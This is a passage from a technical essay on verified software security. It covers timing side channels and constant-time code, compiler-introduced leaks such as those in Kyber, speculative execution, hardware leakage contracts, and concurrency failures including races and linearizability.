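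Murray and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from a new scheduler and one minor change, their proof left the kernel no more secure than before. But because of the proof, a security reviewer now mostly has to check its assumptions. This check matters because if somebody moved seL4 to a processor with extra registers and forgot to clear them when switching partitions, the proof might still go through while one partition read what another had left there.

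The theorem does not cover timing. A partition can delay the start of the next one by making a system call just before its own time slice ends, or affect how quickly another partition's data arrives by filling a shared cache. Murray and colleagues doubted that anyone could completely eliminate timing channels on ordinary modern hardware, and thought the best one could do was slow them down. Five years later, in *Stop the Leaks!*, Heiser (2018) still described the isolation that seL4's proofs provide as "spatial isolation only".

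## Can running time reveal a secret?

The ordinary version of Check returns as soon as it finds a mismatch. Under the simple cost model used earlier, it takes 3i + 4 steps when the first mismatch is at position i. A guess with a wrong first byte takes 4 steps, and a guess in which only the last byte is wrong takes 49. Anyone who can time the function precisely can work out how many bytes at the start of the guess are right, which is enough to find the secret one byte at a time:

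1. Submit up to 256 guesses that differ only in the first byte. The wrong ones take 4 steps and the right one takes at least 7.
2. Keep the right byte and try every value of the second. The wrong ones now take 7 steps and the right one at least 10.
3. Continue in the same way up to the last byte, where the right value makes Check return true.

This takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, although the secret has 2¹²⁸ possible values.

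The count assumes that every step takes the same time, that nothing else affects the reply, and that the service permits 4,096 attempts. Real measurements contain random error, so the attacker has to average many of them. The average of n independent measurements has an error about √n times smaller than a single one, so the number of measurements grows with the square of the noise. Suppose one more pass through the loop takes a nanosecond and the error has a standard deviation of 10 nanoseconds. Averaging 10,000 calls per guess reduces it to 0.1 nanoseconds, which makes a mistake unlikely even over 4,096 guesses, but the attack now takes 41 million calls. With an error of a microsecond it takes 410 billion. (A clever attacker needs fewer, because most wrong bytes can be ruled out early.)

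A limit on failed logins would stop all of these attacks on Check. But a web server has to perform secret-key operations for anyone who connects, so cryptographic code can rarely rely on such a limit.

An early timing attack recovered passwords on the TENEX operating system (Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues, *KyberSlash*, 2025). Cryptographers became widely aware of the danger in 1996, when Paul Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed how to recover entire private keys. His main target was an exponentiation loop that goes through the secret exponent bit by bit, with an extra multiplication for each 1. An attacker who knows the first few bits can calculate how long the next pass would take for each possible value of the next bit, and subtract that from the measured total times. The variation among the totals falls if the guess is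 right and rises if it is wrong. With 250 measurements, this test picked the right guess over a wrong one in 88.5% of Kocher's trials.

Kocher also considered adding random delays. If an attack needs 1,000 measurements when the timings have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, adding a random delay with a standard deviation of one second raises the number to about 10 million. He thought 10 million measurements were more than most attackers could gather, but not an adequate margin for cryptography.

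### Leakage models and constant-time code

Proving that Check's running time in nanoseconds doesn't depend on the secret would require an exact model of the processor. A leakage model avoids this by specifying what each step of a program reveals to an attacker. Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues (2016), in *Verifying Constant-Time Implementations*, describe three kinds of leakage:

| Operation | What leaks | Why |
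|---|---|---|
| Branch or loop test | Whether the condition is true | The two paths can take different times |
| Memory access | The address | Data in the cache arrives faster |
| Variable-time instruction, such as division | The size of the operands | Some operands take more cycles |

Let leak(L, H) be everything that a run with public inputs L and secret inputs H reveals, in order. A program is constant-time if

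leak(L, H₁) = leak(L, H₂) for all L, H₁ and H₂

The constant-time property is noninterference with the leakage treated as the output. The name is a little misleading, because the running time may still depend on public inputs such as the length of an array.

The ordinary Check fails at its first comparison. If the guess starts with 7, the test for a mismatch is false for a secret that starts with 7 and true for one that starts with 9. Here is a constant-time version:

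```
diff := 0
i := 0
while i < 16:
    diff := diff OR (secret[i] XOR guess[i])
    i := i + 1
return (diff = 0)
```

The loop always makes sixteen passes and reads the same addresses in the same order. OR never turns a 1 back into a 0, so `diff` can't wrap around as the 8-bit sum did, and it ends at 0 only if all the bytes match. If the compiler turns the last line into a branch, the branch reveals only the result, which Check returns anyway.

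To allow for such cases, Almeida and colleagues compare only runs that also end with the same public outputs. Their example is a decryption function from the NaCl library that returns early when a message is forged. The early return depends on the secret key, but it reveals no more than the return value does. The ordinary Check still fails this looser test, because it can return false for two secrets after different numbers of passes.

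Removing one leak can leave another, as another of their examples shows. It copies part of an array, starting at a secret position. The simplest code branches on whether each element lies in the range. A version without that branch still leaks the position through the addresses it writes to, and through a remainder operation that may compile to a division. The version that removes all these leaks loops over every pairing of an input element with an output position, so copying 16 elements out of 1,000 takes 16,000 loop iterations instead of 1,000.

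### Fixed running time

One could instead keep the early exit and have Check wait until a full millisecond has passed before it replies. Kocher explains that this may not work because the system may become more responsive or draw less power once the real work is over, and some operating systems reveal how much processor time each program has used.

Another approach is to make both sides of a branch take the same time. *Protecting Cryptographic Libraries against Side-Channel and Code-Reuse Attacks* (2024) describes constant-resource programming, which adds useless instructions to the faster side. *DISARM* (2026) presents a tool that pads code until the timing differences on the actual device are small enough. But the branch still depends on the secret, and another program on the same processor may be able to tell which side ran from its effects on the cache or the branch predictor.

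Constant-time code needn't have a fixed running time. The constant-time Check takes longer when its arrays aren't in the cache, which is harmless as long as the delay doesn't depend on their contents. So neither property implies the other. Almeida and colleagues add that the stricter constant-time rule is much easier to verify automatically than a requirement that the total time stay within a narrow range.

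### KyberSlash

Kyber, which the US standards agency NIST has standardized as ML-KEM, is a method for agreeing on a secret key that should resist attacks by quantum computers. Its reference code carefully avoided secret-dependent branches and addresses, but it contained a secret-dependent division. To decode a message, the program turns each of 256 noisy numbers t into a bit:

bit = ⌊(2t + 1664) / 3329⌋ mod 2

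The formula gives the right bit for every t, but t is secret, and many processors take longer to divide some numbers than others.

Compilers usually replace division by a fixed number with a faster multiplication, so a programmer who checked the compiled code might well have found no division in it. But when Bernstein and colleagues set the compiler gcc to minimize code size, a common choice for small devices, it kept the division. According to the *KyberSlash* website, gcc keeps the division on RISC-V processors even when optimizing for speed.

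On a Raspberry Pi 2, the division takes about 20 cycles longer once t reaches 833. The attacker sends a specially made ciphertext for which t depends on just one coefficient s of the secret key, a whole number from −3 to 3. In one example,

t = (208 − 72·s) mod 3329

If s is 3, t is 3321 and the division is slow. For every other s, t lies between 64 and 424 and the division is fast. The attacker uses similar ciphertexts to distinguish the remaining values of s, then moves on to the next of the 512 coefficients, much as the attack on Check moves on to the next byte. The attack recovered the key in all ten runs, which took between two and four hours each.

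A second group of divisions was easier to exploit. They occur when the program encrypts the decoded message again to check for tampering. The results show how strongly noise affects the number of measurements:

| Set-up | Decryptions timed | Keys recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex-M4 chip, exact cycle counts from the chip itself | 6,144 | 10 of 10 |
| Cortex-M4 chip, timed by a second device | 24,576 | 10 of 10 |
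| Cortex-A55, a smartphone processor, with noisy counts | 36,864,000 | 1 of 1 |

The exact cycle counts wouldn't normally be available to an outsider, so the second row is the more realistic threat.

In December 2023, Kyber's developers replaced the divisions with explicit multiplications. For the decoding line, one such replacement is

bit = ⌊(2t + 1665) × 80,635 / 2²⁸⌋ mod 2

Dividing by 2²⁸ means dropping the lowest 28 bits, which processors do without a division instruction. The two formulas agree for every t from 0 to 3328, so the leaking line and the repaired one satisfy the same contracts about results. Some processors also multiply in variable time, and the repair may not be enough on those.

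### Proving that code is constant-time

Almeida and colleagues' tool, ct-verif, builds on self-composition, but its product program runs the two copies in step instead of one after the other. Before each branch, the tool inserts an assertion that the condition has the same value in both copies, and before each memory access, it inserts an assertion that the addresses are equal. If a verifier proves that no assertion can fail, the program is constant-time for branches and addresses.

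Two runs that take different paths already violate the policy, so the product program has no more paths than the original (branches that depend on public outputs need separate treatment). The loop invariants are also simple. For the constant-time Check, i = i′ is enough, and ct-verif finds such equalities automatically. For NaCl's SHA-512 code, which is about 20,000 lines in the verifier's language, building the product took 39 seconds and verifying it took 4 seconds. *CT-LLVM* (Zhang and Barthe, 2025) reports a more recent large-scale analysis that found new vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries.

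However, the ct-verif prototype inserts no assertions about the operands of a division, so it would have found nothing wrong with Kyber's decoding line.

The library HACL\* uses types to guard against timing leaks. Its secret integers support addition and XOR, but not division, comparison or use as an array index. A programmer can convert a secret integer to a public one only by calling `declassify`, and a reviewer has to check every such call. The early exit in Check would be a type error, and the constant-time version would need one call to `declassify`, for the result.

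Researchers discovered the division in Kyber's decoding step this way while verifying a Rust version of Kyber in F\*. They had labeled inputs as secret by default, and the type checker immediately flagged the division. It missed the divisions in the re-encryption step because they had labeled ciphertexts as public. Ciphertexts sent over a network are public, but the one that the program recomputes during decryption is not. When the team corrected the label, the type checker flagged those divisions too. The labels on basic operations must also be correct, because the type checker accepts them without checking.

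HACL\*'s guarantee covers source code, and a compiler can insert a branch that the source doesn't contain. In *Constant-Time Code*, Pornin (2025) expects failures of constant-time code to become more common and doubts that writing it will remain feasible in general. Bhargavan names Jasmin, a language for writing cryptographic code close to assembly, among the tools that can provide guarantees at a lower level. A verified Jasmin implementation of Kyber never contained the faulty divisions.

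### Testing with dudect and TIMECOP

dudect times a function on two sets of inputs and uses a statistical test to decide whether the times differ. It needs no leakage model, so it can detect a leak whose cause nobody thought of. But the result depends on the inputs. If both sets are random wrong guesses, the ordinary Check stops at the first byte in 255 of 256 cases in each set, and the test finds no difference. If the guesses in one set instead share their first eight bytes with the secret, the leak is obvious. Even with good inputs, dudect can miss a leak that is smaller than the noise or occurs only on another processor.

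TIMECOP looks for timing leaks without measuring time. It runs the compiled program under Valgrind, a tool that can track uninitialized memory, and marks the secret as uninitialized. Valgrind then warns whenever a branch or an address depends on the secret. Bernstein and colleagues extended this check to divisions, and the extended version found all the faulty divisions in Kyber's old code.

They also ran it on 1,283 cryptographic implementations designed to avoid secret-dependent branches and addresses, plus four of New Hope, an ancestor of Kyber. The run took 87 minutes on a 128-core machine and flagged secret-dependent divisions only in New Hope, and only when gcc was minimizing code size. In a wider run on key-agreement code, such warnings came from 556 lines in 139 implementations. Some of these may be harmless, but determining which would be a large project.

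TIMECOP examines only the paths that a test takes through one compiled program. If Check used the early exit only for guesses that begin with eight particular bytes, a test with other guesses would produce no warning. A proof covers all inputs, but only the kinds of leakage included in its model.

A strict policy does not guarantee a small leak either. Brumley (2026), in *SoK*, found that each observation of the BoringSSL library gave a signal several orders of magnitude stronger than an observation of OpenSSL did, even though BoringSSL has the stricter threat model.

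### Do language models write constant-time code?

Recent studies of model-written cryptography provide little evidence on this question because they focus on other mistakes. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) tested three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which newer models have since surpassed. Each model implemented two encryption algorithms in response to four kinds of prompt. Only 23.3% of the 240 samples compiled, and a specialized analyzer found vulnerabilities in 57% of those that did. Recurring failures included reusing numbers that must be used only once and calling library functions that don't exist.

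*CIPHER* (2026) reports vulnerability rates of 56% to 89% in code written by models, even when the prompt asked for secure code. It tested for problems such as fixed initialization vectors, missing authentication and weak key derivation. These rates don't measure how often the models write a comparison that stops at the first wrong byte.

*QuArch* (2025), a benchmark on computer architecture, includes a question about recognizing a timing leak. The code looks for duplicates in a secret array and computes

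```
cond = (elements[i] == elements[j]) && (i != j)
```

In C, the operator `&&` evaluates its right side only if the left side is true, so the program may branch on whether two secret elements are equal. An answer printed with the question, apparently written by a model, contains the mistaken claim that all the comparisons and logical operations run unconditionally. The mistake is easy to make because the line contains no `if`. TIMECOP would flag the branch if the compiler produced one, and Philipp included both TIMECOP and dudect in the checks on his agents' cryptographic code.

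## Does a guarantee proved on source code survive the compiler and the processor?

The constant-time version of Check collects the differences between all sixteen pairs of bytes in a variable `diff` and tests it only at the end. A compiler could add one line to the loop:

```
diff := 0
i := 0
while i < 16:
    diff := diff OR (secret[i] XOR guess[i])
    if diff ≠ 0: return false          (added by the compiler)
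    i := i + 1
return true
```

Once `diff` contains a 1, it can't go back to 0, so the answer is certain and stopping early saves time. The new program returns the same result as the old one for every pair of arrays, but it stops at the first wrong byte, so the attack that finds the secret in 4,096 guesses works again.

Compilers also delete code. Suppose Check loads the stored token into a local array and erases the array before returning, so that the token doesn't linger in memory:

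```
copy := the stored token
same := (copy = guess)                 (compared in constant time)
copy := sixteen zeros
return same
```

No later line reads `copy`, so the third line is a "dead store", which compilers can remove as a standard optimization. Removing it doesn't change the result, but the token stays in memory until something overwrites it. Any bug elsewhere that exposes old memory can reveal the token.

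The early exit is an illustration, though compilers make similar changes. The widely used C compilers GCC and Clang both routinely remove such erasures when optimization is on.

### What a correct compiler preserves

The overflow in the Lean runtime was an ordinary bug below the level of the proof. Here the compiler has no bug at all. A compiler is correct if the compiled program and the source program look the same to an observer, and everything depends on what that observer can see. In 2015, D’Silva, Payer and Song, in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*, illustrated this with two tiny programs:

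```
x := 5;  y := x + 1
x := 3;  y := x + 3
```

Both programs end with y equal to 6, so someone has to see x as well to tell them apart. A compiler may therefore replace one program with the other only if x doesn't count as visible. D'Silva and colleagues point out that work on compiler correctness usually leaves implicit what counts as visible.

In practice, the behavior a compiler must preserve is set by the language standard, which covers a program's results but not its running time, its power consumption or what it leaves on the stack. Proofs about optimizations therefore model the program's state and ignore most of the machine's. In such a model, a function's local variables stop existing when it returns, so erasing them just beforehand makes no difference, although on the real machine their bytes stay in memory unless they are erased.

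Other optimizations have the same effect. Inlining copies a function's body into its caller, which can keep a password buffer in memory for as long as the caller runs. Another optimization calculates a repeated expression only once. If a programmer has padded one branch with three useless multiplications to match the three real ones in the other, the compiler may reduce the padding to one multiplication, and the branches again take different amounts of time.

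An earlier section showed that refinement can lose secrecy, and compiler correctness is a form of refinement. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) showed that checking whether a compiler removed dead stores correctly takes polynomial time, but whether the removal introduced a new leak is undecidable in general. Even for programs with finitely many states, the leak problem is PSPACE-hard, so it almost certainly has no efficient solution. They gave a conservative algorithm that removes a store only if it can show that the removal is harmless. They also proved that security follows from correctness for several other transformations.

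It is unclear who is at fault when a compiler deletes code meant to erase memory. Xu, Lu and colleagues report in *Silent Bugs Matter* that compiler developers expect users to follow the language specification strictly, while users may wrongly assume that their code is secure. The developers are right about the specification, but programmers can't follow a rule that the language can't express. The 2011 C standard does include an erasing function that compilers must not remove, but few compilers support it, and the standard has nothing similar for branches.

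### Measurements of broken constant-time code

Cryptographic code often has to choose between two values, x and y, according to a secret bit. To avoid a branch, programmers turn the bit into a mask:

```
mask := 0 − bit                        (all ones if bit is 1, otherwise all zeros)
return (x AND mask) OR (y AND NOT mask)
```

In 2018, Simon, Chisnall and Anderson, in *What you get is what you C*, wrote such a function in four ways and compiled each with three versions of Clang at four optimization levels, from `-O0` (none) to `-O3`. They compiled it both as a library function and inlined into its caller, which makes 32 combinations per version of Clang. Counting the entries in their tables that contain a branch gives:

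| Compiler | Secret bit passed as a Boolean | Secret bit passed as an integer |
|---|---|---|
| Clang 3.0 | 7 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| Clang 3.3 | 14 of 32 | 6 of 32 |
| Clang 3.9 | 14 of 32 | 6 of 32 |

The later compilers did worse because they recognize more patterns. The compilers never added a branch to the version of the function that split the calculation into small helper functions, but they did when the same calculation was written as a single function. A programmer could not tell from the source which version was safe. The test was hard because Simon and colleagues compiled for the i386, an old 32-bit processor type that has no instruction for choosing between two values without a branch.

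Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, compiled eight cryptographic libraries for six processor architectures at seven optimization levels, using GCC 5 to 13 and LLVM 5 to 18 (LLVM is the compiler framework that Clang belongs to). They planned 6,608 binaries, of which 5,716 compiled. They ran the cryptographic functions in an emulator with different secret keys and all other randomness fixed, so any difference between two traces had to come from the key. They then removed the leaks they could identify as already present in the source.

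They found secret-dependent branches or jumps in 429 binaries (7.5%) and secret-dependent memory addresses in 368 (6.4%). Five of the eight libraries were affected, including HACL\*, whose source code had been proved constant-time. Its selection function uses masks like the one above. For RISC-V and 32-bit x86 processors, LLVM 13, 14 and 15 turned the masks into branches at every optimization level except `-O0`. For two other architectures, versions 14 and 15, when optimizing for size, loaded the chosen value from an address that depended on the secret bit, which leaks the bit through the cache.

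Some of the compiler's changes don't save time. The Botan library XORs a number with a carry that is often zero, and LLVM 15 for RISC-V inserted a branch that skips the XOR when the carry is zero. Schneider and colleagues note that the branch is slower than the XOR. Turning optimization off doesn't always prevent such branches. GCC added a similar one to Botan's 128-bit addition on two architectures even at `-O0`.

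The percentages are shares of a grid of test cases, not of the software people run. A MIPS binary counts as much as one for x86-64, and the common architectures had fewer problems. The study also didn't assess whether an attacker could exploit each leak. On the other hand, it could find leaks but not rule them out, and it didn't check for variable-time instructions such as division.

A case from June 2024 shows that a single branch can be enough. About six months after Kyber's developers had removed the leaking divisions from their reference code, Purnal (2024), in *Compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber reference implementation*, reported that Clang 15 to 18 put a branch into another function. The function turns each bit of a secret message into the number 0 or 1665:

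```
source       coefficient := (0 − bit) AND 1665

compiled     coefficient := 0
             if bit = 1: coefficient := 1665
```

The branch appeared on x86 processors at `-O1` and `-Os` (optimize for size). It also appeared at `-O2` and `-O3` if the programmer had turned off vectorization, which processes several numbers at once. With plain `-O2` or `-O3`, the binary contained both a leaking version and a vectorized version, and in practice seemed to run the vectorized one.

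Purnal's demonstration recovered a complete ML-KEM-512 key in under ten minutes on his laptop, using only the total time of each decryption. The branch's effect on that total was detectable even though a decryption takes more than 100,000 cycles, according to PQShield, Purnal's employer. The attack ran on the same machine as the victim, so it doesn't show that the leak is exploitable over a network.

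The developers fixed the problem by moving the selection to a separate file, because a compiler normally optimizes one file at a time. In the discussion under Purnal's report, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein asked whether link-time optimization, which works across files, would undo the fix. He prefers to XOR such bits with a `volatile` variable that always holds 0. Because `volatile` means that something outside the program may change the variable, the compiler can't assume that the result is only one bit. Bernstein describes this defense as a bet that compiler writers won't dare to optimize away a volatile load.

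### Keeping the guarantee through compilation

A better remedy is a compiler proved to preserve constant time. The core of one such proof is short. Let leakS(L, H) be what the source program leaks for public inputs L and secret inputs H, and leakT(L, H) what the compiled program leaks. Suppose that for each program there is a function f such that

leakT(L, H) = f(leakS(L, H)) for all L and H

The function f might drop an address because the compiler now keeps that variable in a register, or add a read from a fixed place on the stack. If the source leaks the same thing for two secrets, f gives the same result for both, so the compiled program is constant-time too. The early exit at the start of this section fails the condition. For a fixed guess, the source of Check leaks the same sixteen passes for every wrong secret, but the compiled loop stops at different positions for different secrets,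 so f would have to give different results for the same argument, which no function can do.

In 2020, Gilles Barthe and co-authors published a machine-checked proof that a slightly modified version of the verified C compiler CompCert preserves the constant-time property. Researchers have proved the same for the Jasmin compiler. Barthe calls it perhaps surprising that existing verified compilers mostly preserve this property. Others have since extended Jasmin to overwrite the stack before a sensitive function returns, which addresses the problem of compilers deleting erasure code. But few projects use such compilers, which support fewer processors than GCC and Clang and, at least in CompCert's case, produce slower code.

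Developers can instead check the final binary. TIMECOP checks the paths that a test takes, and by late June 2024 Bernstein's benchmarking project ran it automatically on 1,307 implementations. A formal analysis of the binary can cover every path. Either way, the result applies to one binary, so anyone who recompiles the library with another compiler has to repeat the check. Schneider and colleagues observe that libraries would have to distribute certified binaries instead of source code, which would be a considerable burden for every release. Bhargavan acknowledges that the developers of libcrux, his own company's verified library, follow careful coding practices but don't prove that the compiled program resists side channels.

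Developers can also avoid the compiler by writing assembly and proving theorems about the machine code, as Amazon does for s2n-bignum. Bernstein argues that such proofs are easier than proofs about C because the meaning of C is so complicated. However, each type of processor needs its own code and its own proof.

The remaining option is to let programmers tell an ordinary compiler what they want. Simon and colleagues added constant-time selection to Clang in 2018, but LLVM never adopted it. In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits proposed a new version, `__builtin_ct_select(condition, a, b)`, which returns a or b and which the optimizer must not turn into a branch. On x86-64 it becomes a conditional move, and on processors without a suitable instruction it becomes masks that later stages leave alone. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic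 code* (2025) reports that in initial tests the property survived at every optimization level. (The example in the post has a different problem. Its loop covers only 8 of the table's 16 entries, so it returns 0 for half of the possible indexes, in perfectly constant time.)

The feature has been slow to arrive. In *Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection*, LLVM reviewer Friedman (2025) remained "generally skeptical of this approach". On 22 May 2026 the change was still awaiting approval, and LLVM (2026) recorded one failed test out of about 88,000. The new feature's own test failed because it expected slightly different text in the compiler's output, so the failure doesn't suggest a leak.

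Even if LLVM adopts the feature, it covers only selection. The constant-time Check contains no selection, so a compiler could still add an early exit to its loop. Trail of Bits plans to add functions for arithmetic and whole expressions.

### Speculative execution

Suppose the compiled code is exactly what the programmer intended. The processor may still execute instructions that the program never reaches. In this fragment of a login service, `guess` is an array of 16 bytes, `length` is a variable that holds 16, and the caller chooses i:

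```
if i < length:
    x := guess[i]
    y := table[64 × x]
```

A verifier would accept both reads. Suppose the secret comes directly after the guess in memory, so that guess[16] would be the first byte of the secret. An attacker who shares the processor's cache can then read it:

1. The attacker calls the code many times with i below 16, so the processor's branch predictor comes to expect that the test succeeds.
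2. The attacker pushes `length` out of the cache and calls the code with i = 16. The processor now has to fetch `length` from main memory, which might take 200 cycles.
3. Instead of waiting, the processor assumes that the test will succeed and continues. This is called speculative execution. It reads guess[16], which is, say, 7, and then table[448], and so loads that part of the table into the cache.
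4. The value of `length` arrives and the test fails. The processor discards x and y and continues as if it had never read them, but it doesn't restore the cache.
5. The attacker measures how long it takes to read each of the 256 places in the table. Only the place for 7 is fast.

Researchers disclosed this attack, a variant of Spectre, in January 2018. It doesn't contradict any proof about the code, because in every run that the language defines, x is a byte of the public guess. Even the addresses therefore depend only on public data, and the fragment is constant-time.

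Speculative constant time is the stronger property that excludes the attack. Sunjay Cauligi and co-authors gave a definition in 2020. In simplified form, it adds the processor's predictions to the leakage as a third input, D, and lets the attacker choose them:

leak(L, H₁, D) = leak(L, H₂, D) for all L, H₁, H₂ and D

Ordinary constant time is the special case in which every prediction is right. The fragment violates the stronger property because its leakage depends on the secret when D contains the prediction that the test succeeds for i = 16. With that prediction, the fragment leaks address 448 if the secret starts with 7 and address 576 if it starts with 9.

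The constant-time Check can leak too. Suppose the processor predicts that the loop ends after one pass. It then evaluates `diff = 0` when `diff` covers only the first byte, and if the caller branches on the result, the branch reveals whether that byte was right. The processor soon corrects the misprediction and returns the proper answer. This leak would be hard to exploit because the test on `i` takes little time, and it would be impossible if the compiler had replaced the loop with sixteen copies of its body. A proof of ordinary constant time wouldn't distinguish the version with the loop from the one without it.

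The simplest defense is a fence, an instruction that makes the processor wait until it knows the outcome of the test. Speculative load hardening is a faster alternative that computes a mask from the test's condition. The mask leaves values unchanged if the prediction was right and blocks or erases them if it was wrong. According to LLVM's documentation, a large server program handled 62% fewer requests per second with fences after the branches and 29% fewer with load hardening.

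Cryptographic code can be protected with much less slowdown if a type checker works out which values need protection. In 2023, Basavesh Shivakumar and co-authors protected a Jasmin library this way, slowing Kyber by less than 1%. All these defenses address mispredicted branches. Processors also predict other things, such as a function's return address, and the Spectre variants that exploit those predictions need their own defenses.

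A correct optimizer could also delete the masks that load hardening adds, because they change nothing unless the processor makes a wrong prediction. LLVM therefore inserts them late in compilation, after most optimizations have run.

### Leakage contracts for hardware

Constant-time code relies on the assumption that a processor leaks addresses and branches but not the data it merely loads, stores or combines. In 2024, the GoFetch attack showed that this is false for some Apple processors. Their prefetcher, which loads data into the cache before the program accesses it, examines values in memory. If a value looks like an address, it loads whatever is stored there.

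The masked selection can reveal its secret bit this way. Suppose an attacker sets x to a valid address and y to zero. The function stores x or y in memory according to the secret bit, without a branch. When the program later reads that part of memory, the prefetcher follows the address only if the function chose x, and the attacker can detect this through the cache. GoFetch recovered keys from four cryptographic implementations, including Kyber, because the prefetcher used the secret as an address even though the programs never did.

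One can reply that this is a fault of documentation, and that manufacturers should state what their processors leak. Marco Guarnieri and co-authors proposed such hardware-software contracts in 2021. A contract assigns to each program p and starting state s a list of everything the processor is allowed to reveal. The processor satisfies the contract if, for all p, s₁ and s₂,

contract(p, s₁) = contract(p, s₂) implies hardware(p, s₁) = hardware(p, s₂)

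where hardware(p, s) is what an attacker can actually measure. The programmer then has to prove only that the contract's list doesn't depend on secrets. Together, the two statements imply that the attacker's measurements don't depend on them either.

The reply is good because it separates two jobs that a leakage model combines, and it shows which proofs a new discovery affects. But an accurate contract can be useless to programmers. For the processors that GoFetch attacked, the contract would have to list data values in memory among the things that may leak, and almost no program that stores a secret could then be proved secure.

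Manufacturers therefore also have to offer a way to switch the leak off. Arm processors have a setting called DIT (data-independent timing), which guarantees that certain instructions take the same time whatever their data. It also disables the prefetcher on Apple's M3, but not on the M1 or M2. The guarantee of Clang's new selection function sometimes depends on such settings too. Tatham (2025), in *Add llvm.ct.select intrinsic with generic SelectionDAG lowering*, asked its developers to mention this, for example that DIT may have to be set while the code runs.

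Someone must also show that the processor satisfies the contract. Researchers have proved this for a few small processors whose designs are public. Manufacturers keep the designs of commercial processors secret, so outsiders can only test them. Revizor, for example, runs random programs on a real processor and looks for pairs of runs that the contract treats as identical but that leave different traces in the cache. It has found violations on Intel processors, but when it finds none, that result applies only to the programs it ran.

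## What can go wrong when several threads run at once?

A thread is a sequence of instructions that runs alongside others in the same program and shares memory with them. A login service might run Check in one thread while another thread replaces a stolen token by copying a new one over it, byte by byte. The ordinary version of Check can then go wrong as follows:

1. Check compares the first eight bytes of the guess with the old token, and they match.
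2. The other thread overwrites all sixteen bytes of the secret.
3. Check compares the last eight bytes of the guess with the new token. They match too, so Check returns true.

The accepted guess is half the old token and half the new one, so it equals neither. An attacker gains little from this, since anyone who knew the whole old token could have logged in a moment earlier. The same mistake in a program that moves money could be expensive.

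The proof of Check used the loop invariant that secret[k] = guess[k] for every k below i, and showed that each pass of the loop preserves it. The replacement isn't part of the loop, so the proof doesn't cover it. Hoare's rules assume that memory changes only when the program itself changes it, so whatever holds after one command still holds before the next. Here the invariant becomes false in step 2, while Check is doing nothing. The clause "modifies nothing" doesn't rule this out, because it restricts only what Check writes.

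Tests are unlikely to find the problem. If each thread takes sixteen steps, one per byte, the steps can interleave in about 601 million ways, and a test tries only the one the scheduler happens to pick.

### Races, deadlocks and starvation

A **data race** occurs when two threads access the same memory location at the same time without synchronization and at least one of them writes. For example, if two threads each add 1 to a counter of failed logins, both may read 5 and write 6, so one failure goes uncounted. Programmers usually prevent this with a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time.

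An **atomicity violation** occurs when another thread intervenes in a series of operations that should happen as a unit. Suppose the service allows five failed attempts. It takes the lock to read the counter, releases it, and takes it again later to add 1. Two threads can both read 4 and both allow another guess, for a total of six. If an attacker sends a thousand requests at once, the service might let them try a thousand PINs. This program has no data race, because it takes the lock for every access. Similarly, a version of Check that took the lock separately for each byte would have no data race, but would still accept the mixed guess.

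In a **deadlock**, each thread waits for something the other holds. For example, one thread has locked the token and is waiting for the audit file, while the other has locked the audit file and is waiting for the token.

In a **livelock**, the threads keep running but make no progress. Suppose each of two threads releases its first lock whenever the second is taken, then tries again. If they stay in step, they can repeat this forever.

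**Starvation** means one thread waits forever while another makes progress. For example, suppose one thread checks guesses in a loop and retakes the lock as soon as it releases it. A second thread that needs the lock to replace a stolen token may then never get it.

Safe Rust rules out data races at compile time, but it doesn't rule out any of the other four problems. Kani's default checks, as Delmas and colleagues describe them, cover undefined behavior, panics and a few resource properties, but not deadlocks or atomicity.

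### Safety and liveness

These failures break two kinds of requirement. A safety property requires that something bad never happen, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happen. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the formal definition of liveness. It represents an execution as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the program stops, and a property P as a set of such sequences.

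- P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that lies in P.

Partial correctness is a safety property, because a wrong result is final. Termination is a liveness property, because a program that is still running might yet finish. Total correctness combines the two, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. (This covers only trace properties, so it leaves out secrecy.)

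If a program has not violated a safety property by the time it deadlocks, it usually never will. Suppose the login service deadlocks in state s, so that its execution ends s, s, s and so on. Any violation of a safety property happens at a definite point in the execution. If the program had not violated the property by the time it reached the deadlock, only the repetition of s could violate it. Repetition makes no difference to ordinary requirements about results and memory. Alpern and Schneider mention an exception, the requirement that a variable x change at every step, which they count as a safety property.

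They also count freedom from deadlock as a safety property, which the service violates when it deadlocks. But if the specification omits this property, the service still meets the others. Once deadlocked, it does nothing more, so it can't accept a wrong guess, overwrite a token or send a secret anywhere.

### Linearizability

Check needs a contract that still makes sense when another thread can replace the token. One approach is to treat the token as an object with two operations, Check(guess) and Replace(new), and to give each an ordinary contract, as if operations never overlapped. We then also require overlapping operations to look as if they had happened one at a time. Herlihy and Wing made this requirement precise in *Linearizability* (1990).

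A history is a list of calls and returns. It is linearizable if one can put its operations into a sequence in which

- every result is one that the ordinary contracts allow, and
- any operation that returned before another was called comes before it.

Informally, each operation appears to take effect at a single instant between its call and its return. An operation that hasn't returned yet may be left out, or included with a suitable result.

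Two of Herlihy and Wing's examples concern a queue, where Enq adds an item and Deq removes the oldest one. Time runs from left to right:

```
History 1
thread A   |---- Enq(x) ----|                 |- Deq: y -|
thread B      |- Enq(y) -|     |- Deq: x -|

History 2
thread A   |- Enq(x) -|            |- Deq: y -|
thread B                  |- Enq(y) -|
```

In History 1, the two Enq operations overlap, so either may come first. The first Deq returned x, which means x must have entered the queue first. The sequence Enq(x), Enq(y), Deq: x, Deq: y satisfies both conditions, so the history is linearizable.

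No sequence satisfies both conditions for History 2. Enq(x) returned before Enq(y) was called, so x was the oldest item and Deq should have returned it.

Check fails the same test. If Check comes before Replace, it compares the mixed guess with the old token, and if it comes after, with the new one. Either way it must return false. It returned true, so the history isn't linearizable.

One fix is for both operations to hold a lock from start to finish. Another is to store each token in an array that never changes and have Replace switch a single pointer to the new array. Check then reads the pointer once and takes effect at that instant.

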